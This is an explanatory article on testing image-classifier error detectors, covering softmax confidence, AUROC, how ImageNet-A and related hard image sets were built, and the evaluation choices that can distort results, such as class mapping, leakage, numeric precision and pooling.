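# Testing image-classifier error detectors on ImageNet-A and other natural adversarial images

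## Error detectors and natural adversarial images

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list, even when none fits well. An error detector scores each answer, and it is useful if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers also call this task misclassification detection or failure prediction.

Much of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. Its usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Even very simple detectors do well on the validation images. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that researchers picked because a standard classifier got them wrong. Many of the same detectors do little better than guessing on these photographs. Their performance collapses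 almost completely for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, but falls much less for newer ones.

### From photograph to score

A typical classifier has two parts. The first, the backbone, is a large pretrained network that turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, produces 2,048 features per image, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, produces 768. The second part is a final layer that computes one number for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this step as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the feature list for image x, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds the constants.

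*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, describes pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers label as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes and two features, one that responds to rough grey texture and one that responds to a reptile's outline. (Real features seldom have such clear meanings.) The alligator picture gives 2 on texture and 1 on outline. The texture and outline weights are 1.5 and 0 for "cliff", 0.5 and 1 for "alligator", and 0.5 and −0.5 for "lynx". With all constants at zero, the logits are 3 for "cliff", 2 for "alligator" and 0.5 for "lynx".

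The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class) = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Here the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, which add up to 29.1, so the probabilities are 0.69 for cliff, 0.25 for alligator and 0.06 for lynx. The classifier therefore predicts "cliff". The highest probability, 0.69, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). An error detector can use the MSP directly as its score, with no computation beyond what the classifier has already done.

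Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, which the exponential magnifies. A class whose logit is one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and a class whose logit is four points higher is 55 times as probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this as one reason classifiers so often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Their handwritten-digit classifier assigned a top probability of 91% to an image of random noise.

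Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper made MSP the standard baseline, although its ideas were older. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, trace the option of declining to answer to work on character recognition in 1957, and the use of the top softmax output as a confidence score to papers from 1995 and 2000. Hendrycks and Gimpel defined a set of tasks and measures and tested the score on images, text and speech. They found that wrong answers often had high probabilities, but right answers usually had higher ones.

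### Accepting some answers and referring the rest

A threshold turns a score into a decision. The system acts on the classifier's answer if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise a person looks at the image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the examples of a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera. Both require a decision for each image, which an overall accuracy figure can't provide.

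Setting aside the images with the lowest MSP can greatly improve accuracy on the rest. Galil and colleagues plot the gain for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. About 95% of the answers are right if the user accepts them all, and setting aside the fifth of the images with the lowest MSP raises that to about 99.5% of the remaining answers. A person then has to spend time on that fifth. Using a score with no information about correctness to choose the fifth would take the same amount of the person's time and leave accuracy at about 95%.

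More elaborate scores have not reliably outperformed this one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently outperformed the plain softmax score. Kalita and Singh altered each image mildly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and checked whether the prediction changed. On clean images, their consistency score detected errors less well than MSP in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, it also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

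### AUROC as a count of pairs

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it covers all thresholds and choosing a single one would be arbitrary. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. More simply, AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one.

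Six predictions are enough to show how AUROC is calculated. Three are right, with MSPs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and three are wrong, with MSPs of 0.90, 0.69 (the alligator) and 0.40. They form nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher MSP, with ties counting as half. The right answer at 0.95 is higher than all three wrong ones, the one at 0.80 is higher than two, and the one at 0.55 is higher than one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that assigns scores at random scores 0.5 on average.

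AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it. It also doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. If each wrong answer in the example appeared ten times, accuracy would fall from 50% to 9%, but the AUROC would still be 0.67.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for MSP on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. They also offered a rough scale for AUROC, which they called debatable: 0.9 and up is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor, and 0.5 to 0.6 is a fail.

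### One photograph, four questions

Error detection differs from accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, as the alligator image shows. The classifier labels it "cliff" with confidence 0.69, which counts as one mistake when measuring accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the classifier is right, and it cannot be judged from a single image. A calibrated classifier is wrong on about 31 of every 100 answers to which it gives 0.69, and the alligator may be one of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to none of the known classes. "American alligator" is an ImageNet class, so an out-of-distribution detector should accept the image. An error detector should give "cliff" a low score because the label is wrong.

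Calibration causes the most confusion, because MSP looks like a probability and people ask whether it matches the model's accuracy. Galil and colleagues show that calibration and error detection are different properties, using an example of two models that forecast share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every forecast a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives each right forecast 0.6 and each wrong one 0.4. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right forecasts from wrong ones because it is always the same, so the AUROC is 0.5. An investor could use B's confidence to pick only the right forecasts, since its AUROC is 1 even though it is poorly calibrated.

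Bernhardt and colleagues make the same point by simulation. They gave two models the same predictions in the same order of confidence, but squeezed the second model's scores into the range from 0.9 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, while the AUROC was 0.82 for both. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a real ten-class photograph classifier was also overconfident, with a mean MSP of 0.981 on a set of images of which it got 92.4% right. Its MSP still ranked errors with an AUROC of about 0.92 on test images.

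Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. Bernhardt and colleagues state that this leaves error detection unaffected. That is true with two classes but can fail with more, because MSP depends on all the logits, not just the top two. For example, an image with logits 3, 2 and −5 has an MSP of 0.73, while one with logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2 has an MSP of 0.75. Dividing the logits by two changes these values to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC but lowered it for some models.

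Error detection is harder to separate from out-of-distribution detection, since the same scores often serve for both. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and meets an ape of a breed missing from its training images. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but whether the classifier got it wrong is a matter of fact. They object that many researchers claim to detect a classifier's failures but test only whether a score picks out unfamiliar data. Such a test gives credit for keeping a familiar-looking image even when the classifier has mislabelled it. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one score and threshold to check whether the image belongs to a known class, then another score and threshold to check whether the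 user can trust the label. A mislabelled image of a known class, such as the alligator, should pass the first check and fail the second.

### Photographs that fool classifiers without alteration

Classifiers perform best on images that resemble their training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a system and the data used to test it, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that performance usually drops sharply when conditions change. One reason is that classifiers rely on cues that happened to work during training. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of cows, which appear in green pasture so often that a model may learn to recognise the pasture instead of the cow.

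Jaeger and colleagues distinguish covariate shifts, in which the images change but the original classes still apply, from new-class shifts, in which those classes no longer apply. ImageNet-A is a covariate shift because every image in it belongs to an ImageNet class. Its companion set, ImageNet-O, contains subjects outside the 1,000 classes, such as verdigris, and so tests out-of-distribution detection. The shift in ImageNet-A is large by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two image collections lie in a network's feature space. Hendrycks and colleagues report a distance of about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. They estimate that the graduate students who helped build ImageNet-A still classified roughly 90% of it correctly.

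The word "adversarial" in "natural adversarial image" can be misleading. In most research on adversarial examples, an attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier gets right and computes a small, sometimes invisible change to the pixels that makes the classifier fail. Kalita and Singh limited their attack to changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Such attacks can also inflate the classifier's confidence. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, MSP separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, so the attacked images tended to have the higher top probability.

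ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs rather than images with computed perturbations, so a detector has no clean original to compare them with and no tampering to find. Hendrycks and colleagues made the set adversarial through selection, by gathering a large pool of pictures and removing those that a pair of ResNet-50s classified correctly. Computed perturbations mostly transfer only within one family of networks, but the selected photographs caused errors in every family that they tried. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified about 2% of the photographs correctly.

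Shin and Kim used MSP to detect errors by a ResNet-50 that correctly classifies 80.4% of the ordinary ImageNet validation images. The AUROC was 0.876 on the validation images but 0.554 on ImageNet-A with the same classifier. This means a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time on the validation images and about 55% of the time on ImageNet-A, compared with 50% for random scores.

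AUROC is low on ImageNet-A because ResNet-50's confidence barely differs between its right and wrong answers. Its accuracy is also low, as expected for images selected because they were misclassified, but more errors do not by themselves lower AUROC. The share-price model was right only 40% of the time, yet it gave every correct forecast a higher confidence than every wrong one.

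## How the hard image sets were built and what they select for

Which photographs Hendrycks and colleagues kept for ImageNet-A depended on their choice of classes, on two ResNet-50s and on their own eyes.

### Two hundred classes

They first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, so that any confusion among them would be egregious, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than forgivable, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", common backdrops such as "valley", and classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts 77 organisms, 104 artefacts and 19 others among the 200. A classifier tested on the set chooses only among these classes, so random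 labels would be right 0.5% of the time.

### The filter

The candidate pictures came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled photographs of animals. The users' labels and tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's test images would have been too few, because for some classes none would have passed the filter.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the pictures using two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. One had further training on the 200 classes, and for the other they ignored the logits for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every picture, usually five patches and their mirror images. The researchers deleted a picture if either network labeled any crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%.

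The 15% rule limits the probability of the true class, but not that of the class the network picks. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a different network, a ResNeXt-50, on ImageNet-A. It labelled a stingray "volcano" with probability 0.878 and gave "stingray" 0.03. It labelled a garter snake "stone wall" with probability only 0.322 and gave the snake 0.0005. Both cases fit the 15% rule, so the MSP of a mistake on ImageNet-A can be high or low.

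Some confusions, such as those involving Persian cats and lynxes, turned up far too often among the remaining pictures, so Hendrycks and colleagues made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked images from the shortlist by hand, checking that each was clear and correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes. The manual work on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O took several months.

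For the dragonfly class, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. The two networks' filter left 8,925 (11%), and the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. The students chose 80 of those and could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest examples, dropping even those of middling difficulty, whereas similar filtering in language research removes only the easiest. The filter removed 89% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures because its networks either classified at least one crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show how often it fails on dragonfly pictures in general.

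### Accuracy from 2% to above 90%

The filter networks score zero on ImageNet-A by construction. Other pretrained ResNet-50s also score at or near zero. Li and colleagues measured 0.00%, and *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.21%. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch reached 2.17%. Nearly any ResNet-50 therefore misclassifies these images, whatever its exact weights.

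Changes in training helped little at first. Hendrycks and colleagues tried data augmentation methods, which alter or combine training images. The best of these, CutMix, pastes part of one image onto another and reached 7.3% accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist computed perturbations, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the other 20%. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised its accuracy to 11.41%.

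Larger and newer architectures did better, and so did models trained on much more data. CLIP, for example, learned from images and captions gathered across the internet and classifies a picture by matching it to class names. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo compared 103 public classifiers on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|
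| ResNet-50, retrained | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Res2Net-152, a modified ResNet | 22.4% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | Li and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained on extra data | 83.7% | Li and colleagues |
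| Best of 103 classifiers, 600-image sample | 91.5% | Guo |

The last figure has a sampling error of about ±2 points and is roughly equal to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. ResNet-50 ranked last among the 103 classifiers.

Peychev and colleagues tested 962 models, and 801 of them scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored almost zero. Above 80%, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply, and the rise seems to depend mainly on the number of parameters. The same photographs can therefore be almost impossible for one classifier and easy for another, so a detector's result on them means little unless the classifier is named.

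### What makes the pictures hard

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several kinds of failure. Networks apply a visual pattern too broadly, for example by mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They rely too much on colour and texture. They also associate objects with things that often appear near them, such as shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders.

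Li and colleagues suspected that the background mattered more than this list suggests. They compared the two datasets' pictures of stingrays and red foxes and found more clutter and smaller objects in ImageNet-A, where some stingrays lay on the shore instead of swimming. They also applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a prediction, to 100 random ImageNet-A images. The network misclassified 94, and in about 70% of these mistakes the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

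They tested the idea by having ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each picture. Cropping to the box raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Almost any change to the images could be expected to raise a score of 0%, since they were images that ResNet-50s had misclassified. But networks that were not used to filter the images also improved. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.85% to 34.80%, and EfficientNet-B7 from 38.09% to 49.29%.

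Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object, because the network scales its input to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test, keeping each object close to its original size. Accuracy was 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging every picture and keeping only the middle. This works because the objects tend to be near the centre. When the researchers cropped around nine positions, accuracy on ImageNet-A was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position, compared with one to five points higher on most other sets. They warn that a classifier could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting any better at recognising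 objects in unusual forms.

The filter itself may select for images with small objects. Guo applied a simplified version of the filter to ordinary ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes. Among the correctly labelled images that passed, the object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of those classes.

Background and object size explain only part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by leaving out the smallest objects, trimming the background and again removing whatever a ResNet-50 could recognise. Their best network got 49.57% of the remaining 3,286 images right. Two people who had practised on the classes got 79.5% and 76.7% of a 600-image sample right. The objects themselves must therefore be part of the problem, for instance because they are in an odd pose or partly hidden.

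Peychev and colleagues sorted errors automatically by cause and attributed at most 6.2% of the errors on ImageNet-A's images of artefacts to spurious correlations, against 15% on ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet-A figure may understate the role of background, because they count an error as a spurious correlation only if the predicted class often appears together with the true one. A stingray labelled "volcano" would probably not qualify, even if the background caused the mistake. For the best models, their categories explain at most half of the errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 95% on ImageNet.

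### How many labels are wrong

A filter that keeps the images a classifier gets wrong also tends to keep mislabeled images. If a photograph of a lynx is labeled "fox squirrel", a network that answers "lynx" is counted as wrong, and the filter keeps the image. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's validation images, using corrected labels from later annotators. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong. Guo's simplified version of the ImageNet-A filter had a milder effect, raising the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24.1%.

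The published ImageNet-A appears to be much cleaner than that, probably because the students checked every image. Guo asked one volunteer to judge 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 and found 14 wrong labels, or 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the rate for ImageNet as a whole. This estimate is rough. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test, and correcting for such misses raises the estimate to 14%. The share among all 200 images could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided ones have wrong labels. Two AI models used as judges flagged only 4% of a larger sample, but they caught just one of the volunteer's 14 errors, so their lower figure deserves little weight.

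In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) instead looked at images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet images from the relevant classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time when checked against corrected labels. On ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 images and contradicted the label on 14.8% of them. Volkov and colleagues treat the excess, about 12.2% of the 3,541, as label errors, which gives at least 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the set. The same method gives about 1.5% for ImageNet-R and 2.3% for ObjectNet, two sets described below.

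The calculation assumes that the two models share a mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful because the ImageNet-A pictures were chosen for misleading networks, so the true number could be below the calculated lower bound.

Ambiguous classes cause few problems in ImageNet-A. Peychev and colleagues found that overlapping class definitions explained less than 0.8% of errors on it, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues' volunteers removed 127 images (1.7%) for showing several kinds of object or nothing recognisable as the labelled object, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it.

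Even a small share of wrong labels can distort a test of error detectors. The retrained ResNet-50 gets about 163 images right (2.17%), while about 750 images would be mislabeled if a tenth of the labels were wrong. Whenever the network correctly names the object in a mislabeled image, the test counts the answer as wrong and penalizes a detector that rates it as likely to be correct. A classifier with 91.5% accuracy makes so few errors that wrong labels could account for many of them.

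### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the out-of-distribution set, from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-1K's classes come. They first removed all images of those classes. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One example shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not an ImageNet-1K class but looks similar to the class "triceratops".

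Both sets use a ResNet-50 as the filter model, but with different criteria. ImageNet-A keeps images that the model classified wrongly, regardless of MSP. ImageNet-O keeps images with a high MSP, which lowers the MSP baseline's results to about chance level. Every answer on ImageNet-O is supposed to be wrong, so the set alone cannot show whether a detector separates right answers from wrong ones. That assumption does not always hold. Guo cites an inspection that found an object from a known class in 20% of the images.

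### Three sets without a filter model

ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C are also hard for ordinary classifiers, but their makers did not select images by a model's mistakes.

ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories. Crowdworkers were asked to photograph the objects with assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Only 113 categories, with 18,574 images, match ImageNet classes, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The pictures often show several objects, whereas ImageNet's often show just one. The licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune any model, so researchers may test a detector on it but may not use it to adjust the detector.

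ImageNet-R consists of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected it for *The Many Faces of Robustness* by searching, mainly on Flickr, for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid online workers picked out the true examples, and graduate students checked the labels. The original ImageNet annotators were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so most of these styles are new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet.

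ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation images corrupted by computer, for example with blur, fog or changes in brightness. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 75 corruptions, with 15 types at five strengths each. Each corrupted image has a clean original, so a tester can compare a detector's scores for the same picture before and after corruption.

ObjectNet and ImageNet-R help separate the effect of filtering from that of distribution shift in general. Taesiri and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy at 36.18% on ObjectNet and 35.39% on ImageNet-R, about half its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but far above its 0.21% on ImageNet-A. If a detector ranks this network's answers well on the first two sets but fails on ImageNet-A, unfamiliar images and frequent mistakes are not enough to explain the failure. ObjectNet is the closer comparison because, like ImageNet-A, it consists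 of unaltered photographs with cluttered scenes and objects near the centre.

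## Setting up the test

A detector's result on ImageNet-A depends partly on choices the tester makes before computing any score. These choices can change which answers count as right, the scores, or both.

### 1,000 classes or 200

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K produces 1,000 logits, but every photograph in ImageNet-A belongs to one of 200 classes. The tester can keep all 1,000 logits or discard the 800 for classes not in the dataset before taking the classifier's prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of how closely confidence matches accuracy, discards the unused logits for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

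Suppose an image shows an alligator in front of some hills, and the classifier's logits are 4 for "valley", 3 for "alligator" and 2 for "cliff", with the rest too low to matter. With all 1,000 classes, the classifier wrongly predicts "valley", with an MSP of 0.67. "Valley" is not one of the 200 classes, so discarding the other 800 logits changes the prediction to "alligator", which is right, with an MSP of 0.73.

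Discarding the logits of the 800 classes not in ImageNet-A can correct a wrong answer but can't make a right answer wrong, because a true class with the highest of all 1,000 logits also has the highest of the remaining 200. Accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore stays the same or rises. AUROC can rise or fall, because both the scores and the set of right answers change. The answer and its score should come from the same logits, so that the answer "alligator" isn't scored by the classifier's confidence in "valley".

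The 200-class version makes results comparable with most published accuracy figures. If the finished system will choose among all 1,000 classes, the 1,000-class version is more realistic, because the system could wrongly predict "valley".

A class-numbering error can also look like a real result. ImageNet-A's photographs come in 200 folders, one per class. If the software numbers these folders from 0 to 199 but the classifier's outputs run from 0 to 999, the numbers won't match, and nearly every right answer will count as wrong. A tester using a ResNet-50 may not notice, because that model's true accuracy on ImageNet-A is close to zero. Running the same code on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, stored in the same way, exposes the error. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of those right.

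The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so it includes 10,000 ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. These photographs are the fairest baseline, and *Validation and Benchmark Results*, which lists scores for a public collection of pretrained classifiers, uses them to measure each model's drop on ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim's AUROC of 0.876 for ResNet-50 comes from the full validation set, so comparing it with the 0.554 on ImageNet-A also involves a change of classes. That change is unlikely to explain much of so large a fall.

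### Checkpoint, crop and number format

Many sets of trained weights, called checkpoints, share the ResNet-50 architecture. A typical checkpoint scores 0% on ImageNet-A, according to *Validation and Benchmark Results*. If a checkpoint gets nothing right, its AUROC within ImageNet-A is undefined, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

Even checkpoints with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence separates errors from correct predictions. Shin and Kim tested two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data but different fine-tuning. One got 84.5% of the ordinary validation images right, with an AUROC of 0.878 for MSP. The other got 85.1% right, with an AUROC of 0.865. If a paper names only "ViT-B/16", readers can't tell which version it tested.

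Pretraining data matters too, especially for ImageNet-O, whose images come from ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and colleagues advise using it only to test models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, because the task is trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K.

Classifiers also need input of a fixed size. A common recipe scales the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which discards 23% of a square picture. These choices matter more on ImageNet-A than on most sets because its objects tend to be small and near the centre. For example, Taesiri and colleagues' enlarged central crop raised ResNet-50's correct answers from about 7 to about 1,090. AUROCs computed before and after this change would be based on almost entirely different correct answers. The simplest safeguard is to use the checkpoint's own recipe for every set of images.

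The number format can silently weaken the MSP baseline. If the top logit exceeds every other by about 18, the MSP is about 0.99999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit format. Many confident answers then tie, so MSP can no longer rank them. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on BREEDS, a benchmark made from ImageNet photographs. For a vision transformer, the AUROC of MSP was 0.944 with 64-bit numbers, 0.889 with 32-bit numbers and 0.727 with 16-bit numbers. For a convolutional network, it was 0.922 with both 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. A new detector could appear to beat MSP on a transformer only because of rounding, so Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

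### Keeping ImageNet-A out of the detector

Many detectors need fitting or tuning, and a fair test keeps the test images out of both. One example is CANARY, Shin and Kim's detector, which combines MSP with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. Shin and Kim learned what is usual from training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. To decide how much weight to give MSP, they split the ordinary validation set in half, chose the weight that gave the best AUROC on one half and checked it on the other, averaging over five random splits. They used the resulting weight for every shifted set.

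No ImageNet-A image affected that weight, but Shin and Kim use results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R to help justify comparing each image with its predicted class instead of with the whole training set. Their results on ObjectNet, which they held out as a further test, are therefore better evidence that this design works on new photographs.

Tuning a detector directly on ImageNet-A is risky because weak classifiers get so few of its images right. The retrained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments gets about 163 right. With so few, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.023. A tester who tries 20 independent useless settings and reports the best should expect an AUROC of about 0.54. MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-A was only 0.554 for Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, so a little searching could produce a similar result by chance.

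Hendrycks and colleagues excluded ODIN, a well-known out-of-distribution detector, from their ImageNet-O tests because it requires tuning on out-of-distribution data.

Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. A tester might choose the crop, the checkpoint or the layer that supplies the features after seeing results on ImageNet-A. A network pretrained on web images may have been trained on some of the ImageNet-A photographs, which also came from the web. *Validation and Benchmark Results* notes that developers use the ImageNet validation images to select models during training, so even the ordinary baseline is not entirely free of leakage. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* avoids one such overlap by testing on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images, excluding those used for temperature scaling.

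### Three comparisons

An "AUROC on ImageNet-A" could answer any of three questions:

- **Within ImageNet-A:** do right answers on ImageNet-A score higher than wrong answers on ImageNet-A?
- **Pooled:** do right answers score higher than wrong ones in a mixture of ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-A photographs?
- **Set against set:** do ordinary photographs score higher than ImageNet-A photographs, whether or not the answers are right?

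Shin and Kim's figure of 0.554 measures error detection within ImageNet-A. Pooling ImageNet-A with another set can give a much higher figure for a detector that is no better at finding errors within either set.

For example, a classifier might get 90% of the 10,000 ordinary photographs of the 200 classes right, and 4% of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs. It would then have 9,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones on the ordinary photographs, and 300 right and 7,200 wrong on ImageNet-A. The combined pool would have 9,300 right answers and 8,200 wrong ones, which form 76.26 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

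The table shows how many pairs each of two artificial scores gets right, in millions, with ties counting as half. The "set" score gives 1 to every ordinary photograph and 0 to every ImageNet-A photograph, so it can't tell errors from correct classifications within either set. The "upside-down" score separates errors from correct classifications perfectly within each set but places every ImageNet-A photograph above every ordinary one.

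| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Set score | Upside-down score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 9,000 × 1,000 = 9.00 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| Ordinary | ImageNet-A | 9,000 × 7,200 = 64.80 | 64.80 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | Ordinary | 300 × 1,000 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A | 300 × 7,200 = 2.16 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| Total | | 76.26 | 70.38 | 11.46 |
| Pooled AUROC | | | 0.92 | 0.15 |

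The set score has a pooled AUROC of 0.92, despite an AUROC of 0.5 within each set. The upside-down score has a pooled AUROC of 0.15, despite an AUROC of 1 within each set. No real detector is likely to behave like the upside-down score, but it shows how little the pooled AUROC depends on ranking within the sets. Only 2.8% of all pairs are within ImageNet-A, so a detector that went from random to perfect ranking there, with all other pairs unchanged, would gain just 0.014 in pooled AUROC.

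The pooled figure also depends on how many ImageNet-A photographs the tester adds. If the tester adds 750 instead of 7,500 and accuracy stays the same, the set score falls from 0.92 to 0.71.

Pooling suits some purposes, such as testing a system that will receive easy and hard photographs together and apply one threshold to both. Recognising the hard ones is then useful. In this example, refusing every ImageNet-A photograph would raise accuracy on the accepted answers from 53% to 90%, but it would also discard 300 correct answers and catch none of the 1,000 mistakes on ordinary photographs.

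The set-against-set comparison does not measure error detection. The set score gets a perfect 1 on it, while an ideal error detector, which gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, gets only 0.93. The ideal detector loses points for rejecting mistakes on ordinary photographs and for accepting right answers on ImageNet-A. Jaeger and colleagues' objection to judging error detectors by how well they spot unfamiliar data applies here.

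### Whether the winner survives a new mixture

Most comparisons in the literature are between two real detectors, and the one that does better on the benchmark's mixture could do worse on another. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) studied this problem in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* They kept the images within each group the same and varied only the groups' shares of the total.

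Their analysis starts from the same kind of pair counting as in the table. If group g has R_g right answers and group h has W_h wrong ones, then

pooled AUROC = sum over all g and h of (R_g × W_h × A_gh) / (total right × total wrong)

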